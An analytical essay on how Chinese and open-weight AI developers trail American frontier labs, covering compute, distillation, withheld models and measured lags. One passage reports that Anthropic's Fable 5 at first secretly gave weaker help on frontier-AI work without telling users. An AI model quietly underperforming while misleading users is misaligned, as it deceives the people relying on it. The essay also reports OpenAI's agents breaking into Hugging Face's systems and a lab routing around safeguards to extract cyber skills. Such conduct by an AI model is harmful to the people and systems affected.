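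Training compute is more concentrated by country than ownership of computing power is by company. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg added up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database up to August 2026 and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The database covers only notable models, but it suggests that developers elsewhere do very little training at this scale.

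American export controls restrict the AI chips that companies can sell to China. Most of the computing power that Epoch AI counts as Chinese therefore comes from Huawei's Ascend chips and from Nvidia and AMD chips designed to comply with the controls, such as the H20 and the MI308X. The count excludes smuggled chips, so the true total is higher.

It is hard to say how much of China's shortage the controls have caused. Anthropic's spending lead over MiniMax and Zhipu also reflects its own rapid growth in revenue and investment. In April, Epoch AI tentatively judged that the overall gap in computing power between American and Chinese developers had not changed much, although the gap in training compute had grown somewhat. It expected the controls and China's weaker chip industry to keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years, while American companies opened data centres with millions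 of chips each. After that, it thought China was increasingly likely to catch up in chip production. If so, the controls would delay Chinese developers for some years but not shut them out permanently.

### Working around a shortage

Chinese models have stayed closer to the frontier than their developers' chip supplies would suggest. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that world AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate a tenfold gap equals 23 months of growth. Yet the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated in July that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was only about five months behind the best American models. If the leading American developers have anywhere near ten times Moonshot's computing power, efficiency and copying are making up most of the difference.

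Scarcity may account for part of this. A developer short of computing power has more reason to try risky methods that would save it, and loses less than a leader would when a training run fails. DeepSeek produced well-regarded techniques for saving memory and for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and guesses that OpenAI's o1, an earlier reasoning model, took ten times as much. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 matches Anthropic's Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that runs calculations on chips. A follower could use such a model to run more experiments on its existing chips, up to their full capacity.

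Chinese developers can also rent computing through the cloud or buy smuggled chips, and Epoch AI lists both as ways the gap could narrow. Leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also rent computing on an enormous scale, but renting leaves a follower dependent on the owner of the chips and on a government that could extend its controls to cloud services.

Test scores do not show the full effect of a shortage of computing power. As scaling01 argues, a developer with a million of the latest chips can run many more copies of a model, and run them faster, than a rival with older hardware. This matters little for a benchmark, which needs only one copy, but it would matter a great deal if the copies were doing the research. The five-month lag could therefore understate how far behind a follower would be once research was automated.

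### When the shortage slows the leader

A strong need for experiments limits the leader as well. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1 and the supply of chips is fixed, automated researchers cannot cause an explosion unless software progress makes new ideas easier to find. They consider that exception fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause one. If σ is above 1, an explosion remains possible, provided the condition on *r* is met. The prediction that one developer will pull far ahead through software alone therefore depends on labour being able to replace experiments.

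If AI systems do the research, chips matter mainly because those systems run on them. In the equation that Chan and colleagues used for their speed-up, with λ set to 1, a leader needs about 23 months to reach ten times its starting pace. A follower that started with the same software but a tenth of the chips would take ten times as long at every step, or about 19 years in total. This calculation assumes that both chip supplies stay fixed and that the follower learns nothing from the leader, so it illustrates the size of the handicap and is not a forecast.

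If labour cannot replace experiments, the result is much milder. A follower working alone with a tenth of the leader's chips would settle just under two years behind, assuming that research effort rises only with a developer's chips and that both developers' chip supplies grow 3.3-fold a year. Automation would not widen that gap. Once the top developers were using most of the world's AI computing, growth in their chip supplies would slow to the pace of chip production.

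Scale-dependent algorithms could hold the leader back in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help until A reaches T, then add nothing until the developer gets more chips. However, past progress may have favoured large scale only because developers expected to have ever more computing power. A leader whose supply of chips stopped growing could direct its AI researchers towards methods that work in small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. If those methods leaked, they would be especially useful to followers with few chips.

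## Distillation, bought access and models kept inside

Leading developers sell access to their models, so a follower that cannot get the leader's chips can still use the models trained on them. The follower can train its own model on the answers it buys, or it can use the leader's model to do research. A leader can hinder both by keeping its best model for internal use, though it then has less to sell.

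### How distillation works

Strictly, distillation trains a "student" model on all the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to possible next words. Developers who buy access to a rival's model usually see only the finished text, so they train on that, and most people now call this distillation too.

A developer collects a large set of questions or tasks in the areas where it wants its model to improve, sends them to the teacher, and saves the answers, with the reasoning behind them if possible. It then filters out bad answers by checking mathematical results, testing code, or asking a model to grade the rest, and trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers word by word. It usually continues with reinforcement learning, in which the student learns from its own attempts at new tasks. Imitation can bring the student close to the teacher, but only reinforcement learning lets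 it learn things the teacher never showed it.

Distillation can use a small number of examples. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times. In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is appealing because a developer pays for a difficult answer once and can then reuse it.

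### How much it saves

Some of the clearest figures come from DeepSeek, which used its R1 model to train several smaller Qwen models. The training took about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion in total. The table gives the scores Epoch AI reports on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Model size is the number of parameters in use at any one time.

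| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept most of R1's ability. The smallest still did well on MATH but scored less than half as high as R1 on the other two tests. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score by several times on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. A developer that wants one narrow skill can therefore save far more compute than one that wants a generally capable model.

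There is less evidence on broad ability. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models often do worse at recalling facts. Olmo 3 saved training data and the mini models save parameters, and it is unclear how much computing power either saving represents. Epoch AI guesses that the savings from distillation are several-fold but probably not tenfold, which seems reasonable.

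A tenfold shortage represents 23 months of growth. Even a threefold saving would cut that to about 12 months, and a sixfold saving would cut it to about 5. The sixfold saving would be enough to explain why Kimi K3 was only five months behind, although nobody has shown that distillation is the reason.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, thinks distillation is becoming less important. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) argues that models now learn more from their own experience in reinforcement learning than from imitating a stronger teacher. Reinforcement learning requires environments, which are sets of tasks with a way to score the results. In April, *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) added that the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and that followers, many of them Chinese, buy the same ones later at a steep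 discount. Lambert expects this to become harder for followers as training moves from coding into fields such as law and accounting, where more of the data is private.

But a strong teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning, by writing the tasks or grading the student model's attempts. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. A follower still has to run the training on its own chips.

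### The dispute over Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 150,000 exchanges (each a request and Claude's reply) to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, says the three used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

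None of the three labs had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic says it identified them from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies, but outsiders cannot check most of this evidence.

If the figures are accurate, distillation probably mattered much more to some developers than to others. Using Lambert's suggestion of about 10,000 tokens per exchange, Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train the Qwen models. Lambert thinks 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model. At the same rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 billion tokens, probably too few to account for much of its progress.

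The volumes grew after the accusation. In June, Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five of them in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

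| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu AI | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

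If Anthropic counted Alibaba's exchanges the same way both times, at least 122 million of the 151 million came after 5 June.

These totals are a poor measure of training data. They include some traffic that had other purposes. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. The totals also exclude data that developers obtained elsewhere. SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers that had recorded their customers' conversations with Claude, and MiniMax appears to have set up its own reseller through a shell company.

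The American government took up the complaint in April, when the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The State Department asked its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments (TechRadar, *Extraction and distillation*). In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the plan would worry Chinese developers. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft of intellectual property. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said that six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens since 2024 (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026).

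China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the allegations were groundless and that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. It said China would retaliate if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) reported the reply in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, for the state-run *Global Times*. The Straits Times reported that in private talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against real theft but had made no concrete commitments. Distillation itself is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models.

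The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that it is the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had contributed too. Anthropic, which supports export controls, has an interest in the first explanation, because it implies that the controls work and that Chinese developers have got round them by copying. Published evidence shows large-scale distillation, but it cannot settle the disagreement because nobody has shown how good the Chinese models would have been without it.

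Defences have improved since. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes its answers less useful for training. In October, Anthropic said early results showed that its safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). A 99% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave about 1.5 million, or 15 billion tokens at 10,000 per exchange. That is still almost four times as many as DeepSeek used for the Qwen models, although DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning to train on.

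### Buying the researcher instead of the answers

Distillation is mainly a way to catch up. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Parker Whitfill, one of the economists who estimated *r*, has described how a follower might use a leader's model to get ahead. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which builds GPT-7, which builds GPT-8. A follower could then pay to use GPT-8 to build GPT-9, and would have the best model without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

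The argument explains how a follower could catch up cheaply better than it explains how one could overtake OpenAI. OpenAI would also use GPT-8 to build GPT-9, and would probably start months before it offered GPT-8 to anyone else. The follower would finish first only if it used GPT-8 to build its next model much faster than OpenAI did, or if OpenAI slowed down. It would also need its own data and enough chips to test ideas and train the new model. It would not get the methods OpenAI used to build GPT-8, though GPT-8 might be able to work some of them out.

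Still, buying access would remove part of the disadvantage that automation creates for developers with few chips. The AI researchers would run on the seller's chips, leaving the follower's own chips free for experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's baseline model, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips has 10% of the leader's research effort, and buying enough labour to match the leader's would bring it back to 46%. If labour cannot replace experiments, the follower would gain nothing from buying it.

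The price of access limits how much labour a follower can buy. Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens that Fable 5 read and $50 per million it wrote, according to The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). If a day's research takes 500,000 written tokens, as Chan and colleagues assume, each AI researcher costs $25 a day, plus the cost of reading code and results. A thousand of them would cost about $9 million a year, which a small company could afford, but a million would cost about $9 billion. A million would also use about 5% of all the tokens that OpenAI's chips can generate, by Chan and colleagues' estimate, so the seller would probably notice.

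Some followers already use Claude this way. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used it to build training infrastructure and reinforcement learning environments and to study new model designs, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. Neither case shows how much Claude sped up the work, and people were probably still directing most of it at that stage.

### What happens when a leader holds back

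Whitfill asked whether a leader could legally or technically bar competitors from using its model. He thought a leader was more likely to keep its best models for its own use and sell weaker general models, strong but narrow ones, or products made with AI. It could also limit how much any customer used.

In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, which lifts some of the safeguards and is not open to the public. Any customer could therefore buy most of the model's ability, but Anthropic limited Fable's help with building frontier language models, including work on training infrastructure and chip design. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's reason, which was that such help could accelerate developers who might not have comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms already banned customers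 from using Claude to develop competing models.

At first, Fable applied the limits by giving less effective help without telling the user. The system card, which describes the model's abilities and safeguards, estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). Researchers were furious, and Lambert called the policy "appalling", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic apologised within days. It kept the restriction but now tells users when it applies and passes their requests to Opus 4.8, an older model (Willison, 2026). *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, criticises the secrecy but argues that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help others build frontier models, even if its motive is partly commercial.

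So a leader can ban rivals by contract and enforce the ban with software, but this ban is limited. A rival still gets help from Opus 4.8, and much of AI research is ordinary coding, which Anthropic says the restriction hardly affects. The episode also suggests that customers will resist a stricter ban if it affects their own work.

Keeping a model off general sale seems to protect it better. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and that all the campaigns it found targeted models on general sale. It could have missed some, but a large campaign would be hard to hide among so few customers.

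However, a follower that cannot use one model can turn to another. Zhipu gave up trying to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because it judged their safeguards weaker. OpenAI and Google both sell models that rank at or near the top, so if Anthropic alone held back, followers would lose only a little. Withholding would work much better if all three companies did it, or if one of them were so far ahead that its rivals' models were a poor substitute.

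Keeping models inside would also work better if automated research sped up progress. If a leader uses each new model internally for three months before selling it, its customers' tools are three months behind at today's pace. If the leader were improving ten times as fast, the same delay would put those tools two and a half years behind, measured at today's pace. A leader could therefore keep selling models and still stay far ahead of its customers.

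But a leader that withholds its models still has to pay for its chips. Lambert argues that OpenAI and Anthropic need a clear lead in performance to sustain their revenue growth, because many customers would switch to a much cheaper open model that was good enough. If the nearest follower is five months behind, a leader that holds every model back for longer than that ends up selling something no better than the follower's. The leader can wait longer if the follower depends on distilling its released models, because withholding them slows the follower too. Even milder restrictions can inconvenience customers. Toner (2026) told the Senate that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use, and some of Anthropic's customers had to change their software to accommodate its latest safeguards.

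A leading developer whose internal models were doing extremely valuable research might accept lower sales for a while, particularly if investors or a government covered the difference. Anthropic's pause on general releases could give some idea of the commercial cost.

Even a model that nobody can buy can be stolen, and Whitfill thinks theft of the weights is likely. A thief would avoid the price, the usage limits and the ban on rivals. But it would have to run the model on its own chips, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would again have a tenth as many AI researchers. A stolen model also goes out of date. If the leader makes a year's worth of progress every five weeks, a single theft helps only briefly, unless the follower can use the model to keep up or can steal the next one. The accusations about Claude concern its outputs, not its weights, but theft by insiders is a realistic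 danger. Axios reported that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

### Copying the methods

A follower can also copy how a leader builds its models without access to the models themselves. It can learn the leader's methods from published papers and from conversations between researchers. According to Lambert, it is accepted in Silicon Valley that researchers discuss their employers' latest technical secrets with friends, while Chinese developers deliberately share ideas and build on one another's work. Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they change employers. This helps leaders as well as followers, since Epoch AI points out that researchers move from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but also from universities to the richest developers.

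Sometimes a developer can reproduce an advance knowing little more than that it works. The academic team that rebuilt AlphaFold 2 knew the broad design but not the details of the architecture or the training. After seven months its system, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, and may have used around half the computing power. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI has heard, by word of mouth, that Anthropic built its own within only about two weeks of o1's announcement, though OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

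AI agents should make rebuilding faster, though there seems to be no direct measurement of this. Rebuilding a known result suits them better than finding a new one, because the goal is clear and success is easy to check. OpenAI's research intern already handles short, clearly specified work of this kind. But agents cannot do much to shorten training, which took four weeks of RoseTTAFold's seven months. If agents had done the rest of the work ten times as fast, the project would still have taken about a month and a half.

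Rebuilding in a month and a half instead of seven months would be more than four times as fast, but the follower could still lose ground. If agents also made the leader ten times as fast, the leader would make as much progress in that month and a half as it used to make in fifteen months. Before automation, the leader made only seven months of progress while the follower rebuilt. Faster rebuilding closes the gap only if the leader speeds up by less than the follower does, for example because inventing new methods takes more experiments than copying them.

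Automation could also make methods easier to keep secret, since AI researchers presumably won't leave to start a rival company and don't talk with friends at other companies after work. If a few dozen people supervise AI systems that do the work of thousands, far fewer people know enough to take the methods elsewhere. Trammell notes that in some economic growth models, easier secrecy would speed up technological development tremendously.

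However, those few dozen people would each know more, and a rival would have reason to offer them a lot of money. The AI researchers would also leave detailed records, because they share code, results and plans in writing. A thief who copied those records could get the whole company's methods at once, whereas a human researcher who changes jobs takes only what they can remember.

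## Open weights and the measured lag behind the leaders

If a developer publishes a model's weights, a follower does not need to distil or steal the model. It can download the weights and run as many copies as it has suitable chips for. How much this helps depends on how far the best open models trail the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private and sell access.

### What the weights give their holder

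Anthropic can limit how much a customer uses Claude, pass some requests to a weaker model, or close the account. The publisher of an open-weight model has no such control over people who run it themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the publisher cannot monitor these users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that they can remove the model's safeguards and pass on copies. They can also train it further on their own data, for instance to make it better at AI research.

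An open model is also cheap to use for research. Moonshot AI charges $15 per million tokens that Kimi K3 writes, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares models' abilities and prices. An AI researcher that writes 500,000 tokens a day would cost $7.50 a day with Kimi K3 and $25 with Fable 5. A developer that runs an open model on its own chips pays only for the chips and electricity, so its hardware limits how many AI researchers it can run.

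Running a single copy of an open-weight model takes modest hardware. GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI, has 753 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.2's weights would fit in the memory of six of Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chips and Kimi K3's in the memory of twenty, based on the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Running the models takes some further memory. A university could afford this hardware, but not the data centres needed to run a million AI researchers.

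Open weights could help most where researchers are scarce. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. But a developer does not learn how to build a model just by having its weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of the training data.

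People already use these models for attack and defence. In October, Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that had not yet reached users, according to the organisation's *Open-weight models*. Hugging Face, where many developers publish their weights, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

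### Who publishes strong models, and what could stop them

Most of the strongest open models come from China. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks highest on Artificial Analysis's index, and Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi publish competing models. Meta led with its Llama models in 2023 and 2024 and returned to open weights this August. The French company Mistral AI publishes some of its models and sells others only as a service. A newer American company, Thinking Machines Lab, has released a small open model that scores as well as Alibaba's small Qwen 3.8.

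Publishing a model's weights attracts users. Mozilla reports that in August, eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. A foreign customer that won't send its data to a Chinese company can run a Chinese model on its own servers. Publishing the weights may also help a developer that is short of chips, because other companies will host the model on theirs.

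A popular model can also impress investors. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI does not say how much of that rise came from open releases.

As models become more valuable, companies give up more revenue by publishing the weights. Alibaba has kept the weights of its larger Qwen 4 model private. Moonshot still publishes its weights, but it charges almost four times as much for Kimi K3's output as it did for Kimi K2.6's.

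A shortage of chips could also slow releases. The American government has tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu has delayed its releases as a result, according to Tom's Hardware. Better defences against distillation would also hurt Chinese developers, who have been trying to extract the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs*.

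Governments have done less to restrict the publication of model weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights this summer and decided against it. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly does not cover open ones.

### How to measure a lag

Most studies take the best open model, find the first closed model that did equally well, and count the months between the two releases. They differ mainly in how they decide that two models are equally good.

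Epoch AI and CAISI each combine a model's results on many tests into one score, using a method psychologists developed for exams. In CAISI's version, a model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ−δ))). CAISI chooses the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. Epoch AI's index uses whole benchmarks instead of individual tasks, and also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

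CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and scored it 460 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point gap represents a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high.

*How far behind are open models?* measures the lag on 17 separate benchmarks rather than using a combined score. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each one. The questions in eight of the benchmarks are private.

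A simpler method uses Artificial Analysis's index, an average of tests that lean towards coding and office work. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) took each open model that set a new record on this index and looked up the first closed model to score as high. Mozilla instead fitted trends to METR's data on the longest tasks that models can complete half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes.

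AISI tests only cyber skills. It gives models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and has them attack simulated company networks. The attack on the best-known network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open and closed models, general index | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | The same, since January 2026 | 4 |
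| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis's index | 3.4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all fields | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4–7 |
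| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 |

(CAISI names the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched, and the months in its two July rows come from the release dates.)

The studies also disagree about the trend. On Artificial Analysis's index, the lag was widest in December 2024, at 9.8 months, and has since shrunk. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag was narrowest one month later, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. This may be partly because Artificial Analysis scores old models on today's hard tests, where they do so badly that their ranking is unreliable. AISI's latest figure for the lag in cyber skills is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025, whereas Epoch AI's figure for the general lag grew by a month.

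Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI. This lag is longer than the one between open and closed models, partly because Meta's models were among the best open ones early on. Since mid-2024 the two lags have been nearly the same; *How far behind are open models?* gets almost identical results when it counts only Chinese open models.

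### Readings since GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. The table's last two rows are from after that date, and both show lags longer than Epoch AI's general figure of four months, but they cover only two skills. The cyber figure is for GLM-5.3, which was out by August, before Astra, and AISI had already found a lag of up to seven months in cyber skills.

The gap on Artificial Analysis's index doubled from 9 points in June to 18 late in the year. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and Fable 5 scored 60, while late in the year Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Fable 5.2 scored 65. Some of the increase comes from changes to the index, which now includes tests that Chinese models do worse on, such as one for how often a model makes things up. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could reach nine months, but this is a projection of what the restrictions on chips and distillation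 might do.

In mid-2026, the AI vendor Doubleword extended a line of best fit through the same index and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, 2026). Doubleword doubted the result because it relied on a single measure. It is now December, and the best open model is still well behind.

### Whether each catch-up takes half as long

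The research firm SemiAnalysis makes the boldest claim that open models are catching up. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras, each beginning when a leading company makes a breakthrough, such as o1's ability to reason at length. They use different benchmarks for each era because old tests become too easy to show differences between new models. They then measure how long open models take to match each era's first closed model, and find that the time halves with each era.

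The table also shows the reported time between frontier releases and the ratio between that time and the lag. The 17 months for the first era begin in March 2023, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken | Average time between frontier releases | Number of releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
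| o1-preview | DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 51 days | 3.6 |

Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and the halving of the lag depends on which model starts the latest era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5, which most experts regard as the first reliable agent, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests. If the era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the lag falls by less than a third.

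Followers also catch up with models that the leaders have already replaced. Measured by how many releases they trail, followers are no closer than they were in 2024 and may be further behind. This measure is also rough, because more frequent releases may each be a smaller step, but it shows that catch-up time can shrink just because the whole field is moving faster.

Mozilla's fit similarly suggests that the length of tasks that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla calls its fit simplified, and METR has tested few recent Chinese models.

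### What can mislead

Developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score more than its general ability. On the results DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI estimated the lag at eight months, using public and private tests that it chose before seeing any results.

Easy tests also hide differences between models. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 solved 98.6% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 99.5%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. An average over many tests that both models nearly solve would make them look close.

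Private tests can overstate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies' technical faults may lower the scores. OpenAI has had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and this may have helped its models. Closed developers also tend to have more models tested, so one of them is more likely to pass a threshold early by luck. But hosting faults cannot explain the eight-month lag that CAISI found, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check the set-up. The true lag in general ability is therefore probably longer than the three or four months that public tests suggest, though perhaps not as long as ten.

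The gap may be wider in ordinary work than on any of these tests. Kimi K3 beats Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own combination of benchmarks, but they prefer Fable for their daily work. Mozilla reports that Fable leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional tasks. On the usual Elo scale, that means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time.

Comparisons of release dates also leave out models that companies have not released. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, as scaling01 notes. OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days between finishing its training and releasing it. If a leader holds its models for four months and a follower holds its own for one, the follower's real lag is three months longer than the gap between their release dates. According to scaling01, American companies' longer safety tests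 might account for about a month of this difference.

### Looking back and looking forward

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek matched several of its scores with R1 4.3 months later, in January 2025. That lag could be measured only once R1 was out, and nearly all published lags are likewise measured after the follower has caught up. A rival deciding whether to worry about today's best model needs a forecast of how long that model will take to match.

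The age of the American models that a Chinese model matches can differ widely from the time Chinese developers need to match a particular American model. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 matched American models from about five months earlier, but expected Chinese models to take much longer to reach the level of Mythos Preview. Extending the overall Chinese trend gave a projected date of 7 March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model. Extending the trends for Moonshot and Zhipu separately gave 23 and 31 December 2026, both nearly nine months after the announcement.

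Epoch AI's figures suggest the same thing. Its average lag of four months corresponds to a gap of 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took about eight months to make that much progress, releasing the two models in August 2025 and April 2026. A follower 8 points behind and improving at that pace would need about eight months to reach the leader's present level, even though the average lag looking back is four months.

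A sudden advance by the leader therefore does not immediately change a backward-looking measure of lag. Mythos Preview had no effect on scaling01's five-month figure because Kimi K3 was far from matching it. The advance will lengthen the measured lag only once an open model matches Mythos Preview, and only if that takes longer than usual.

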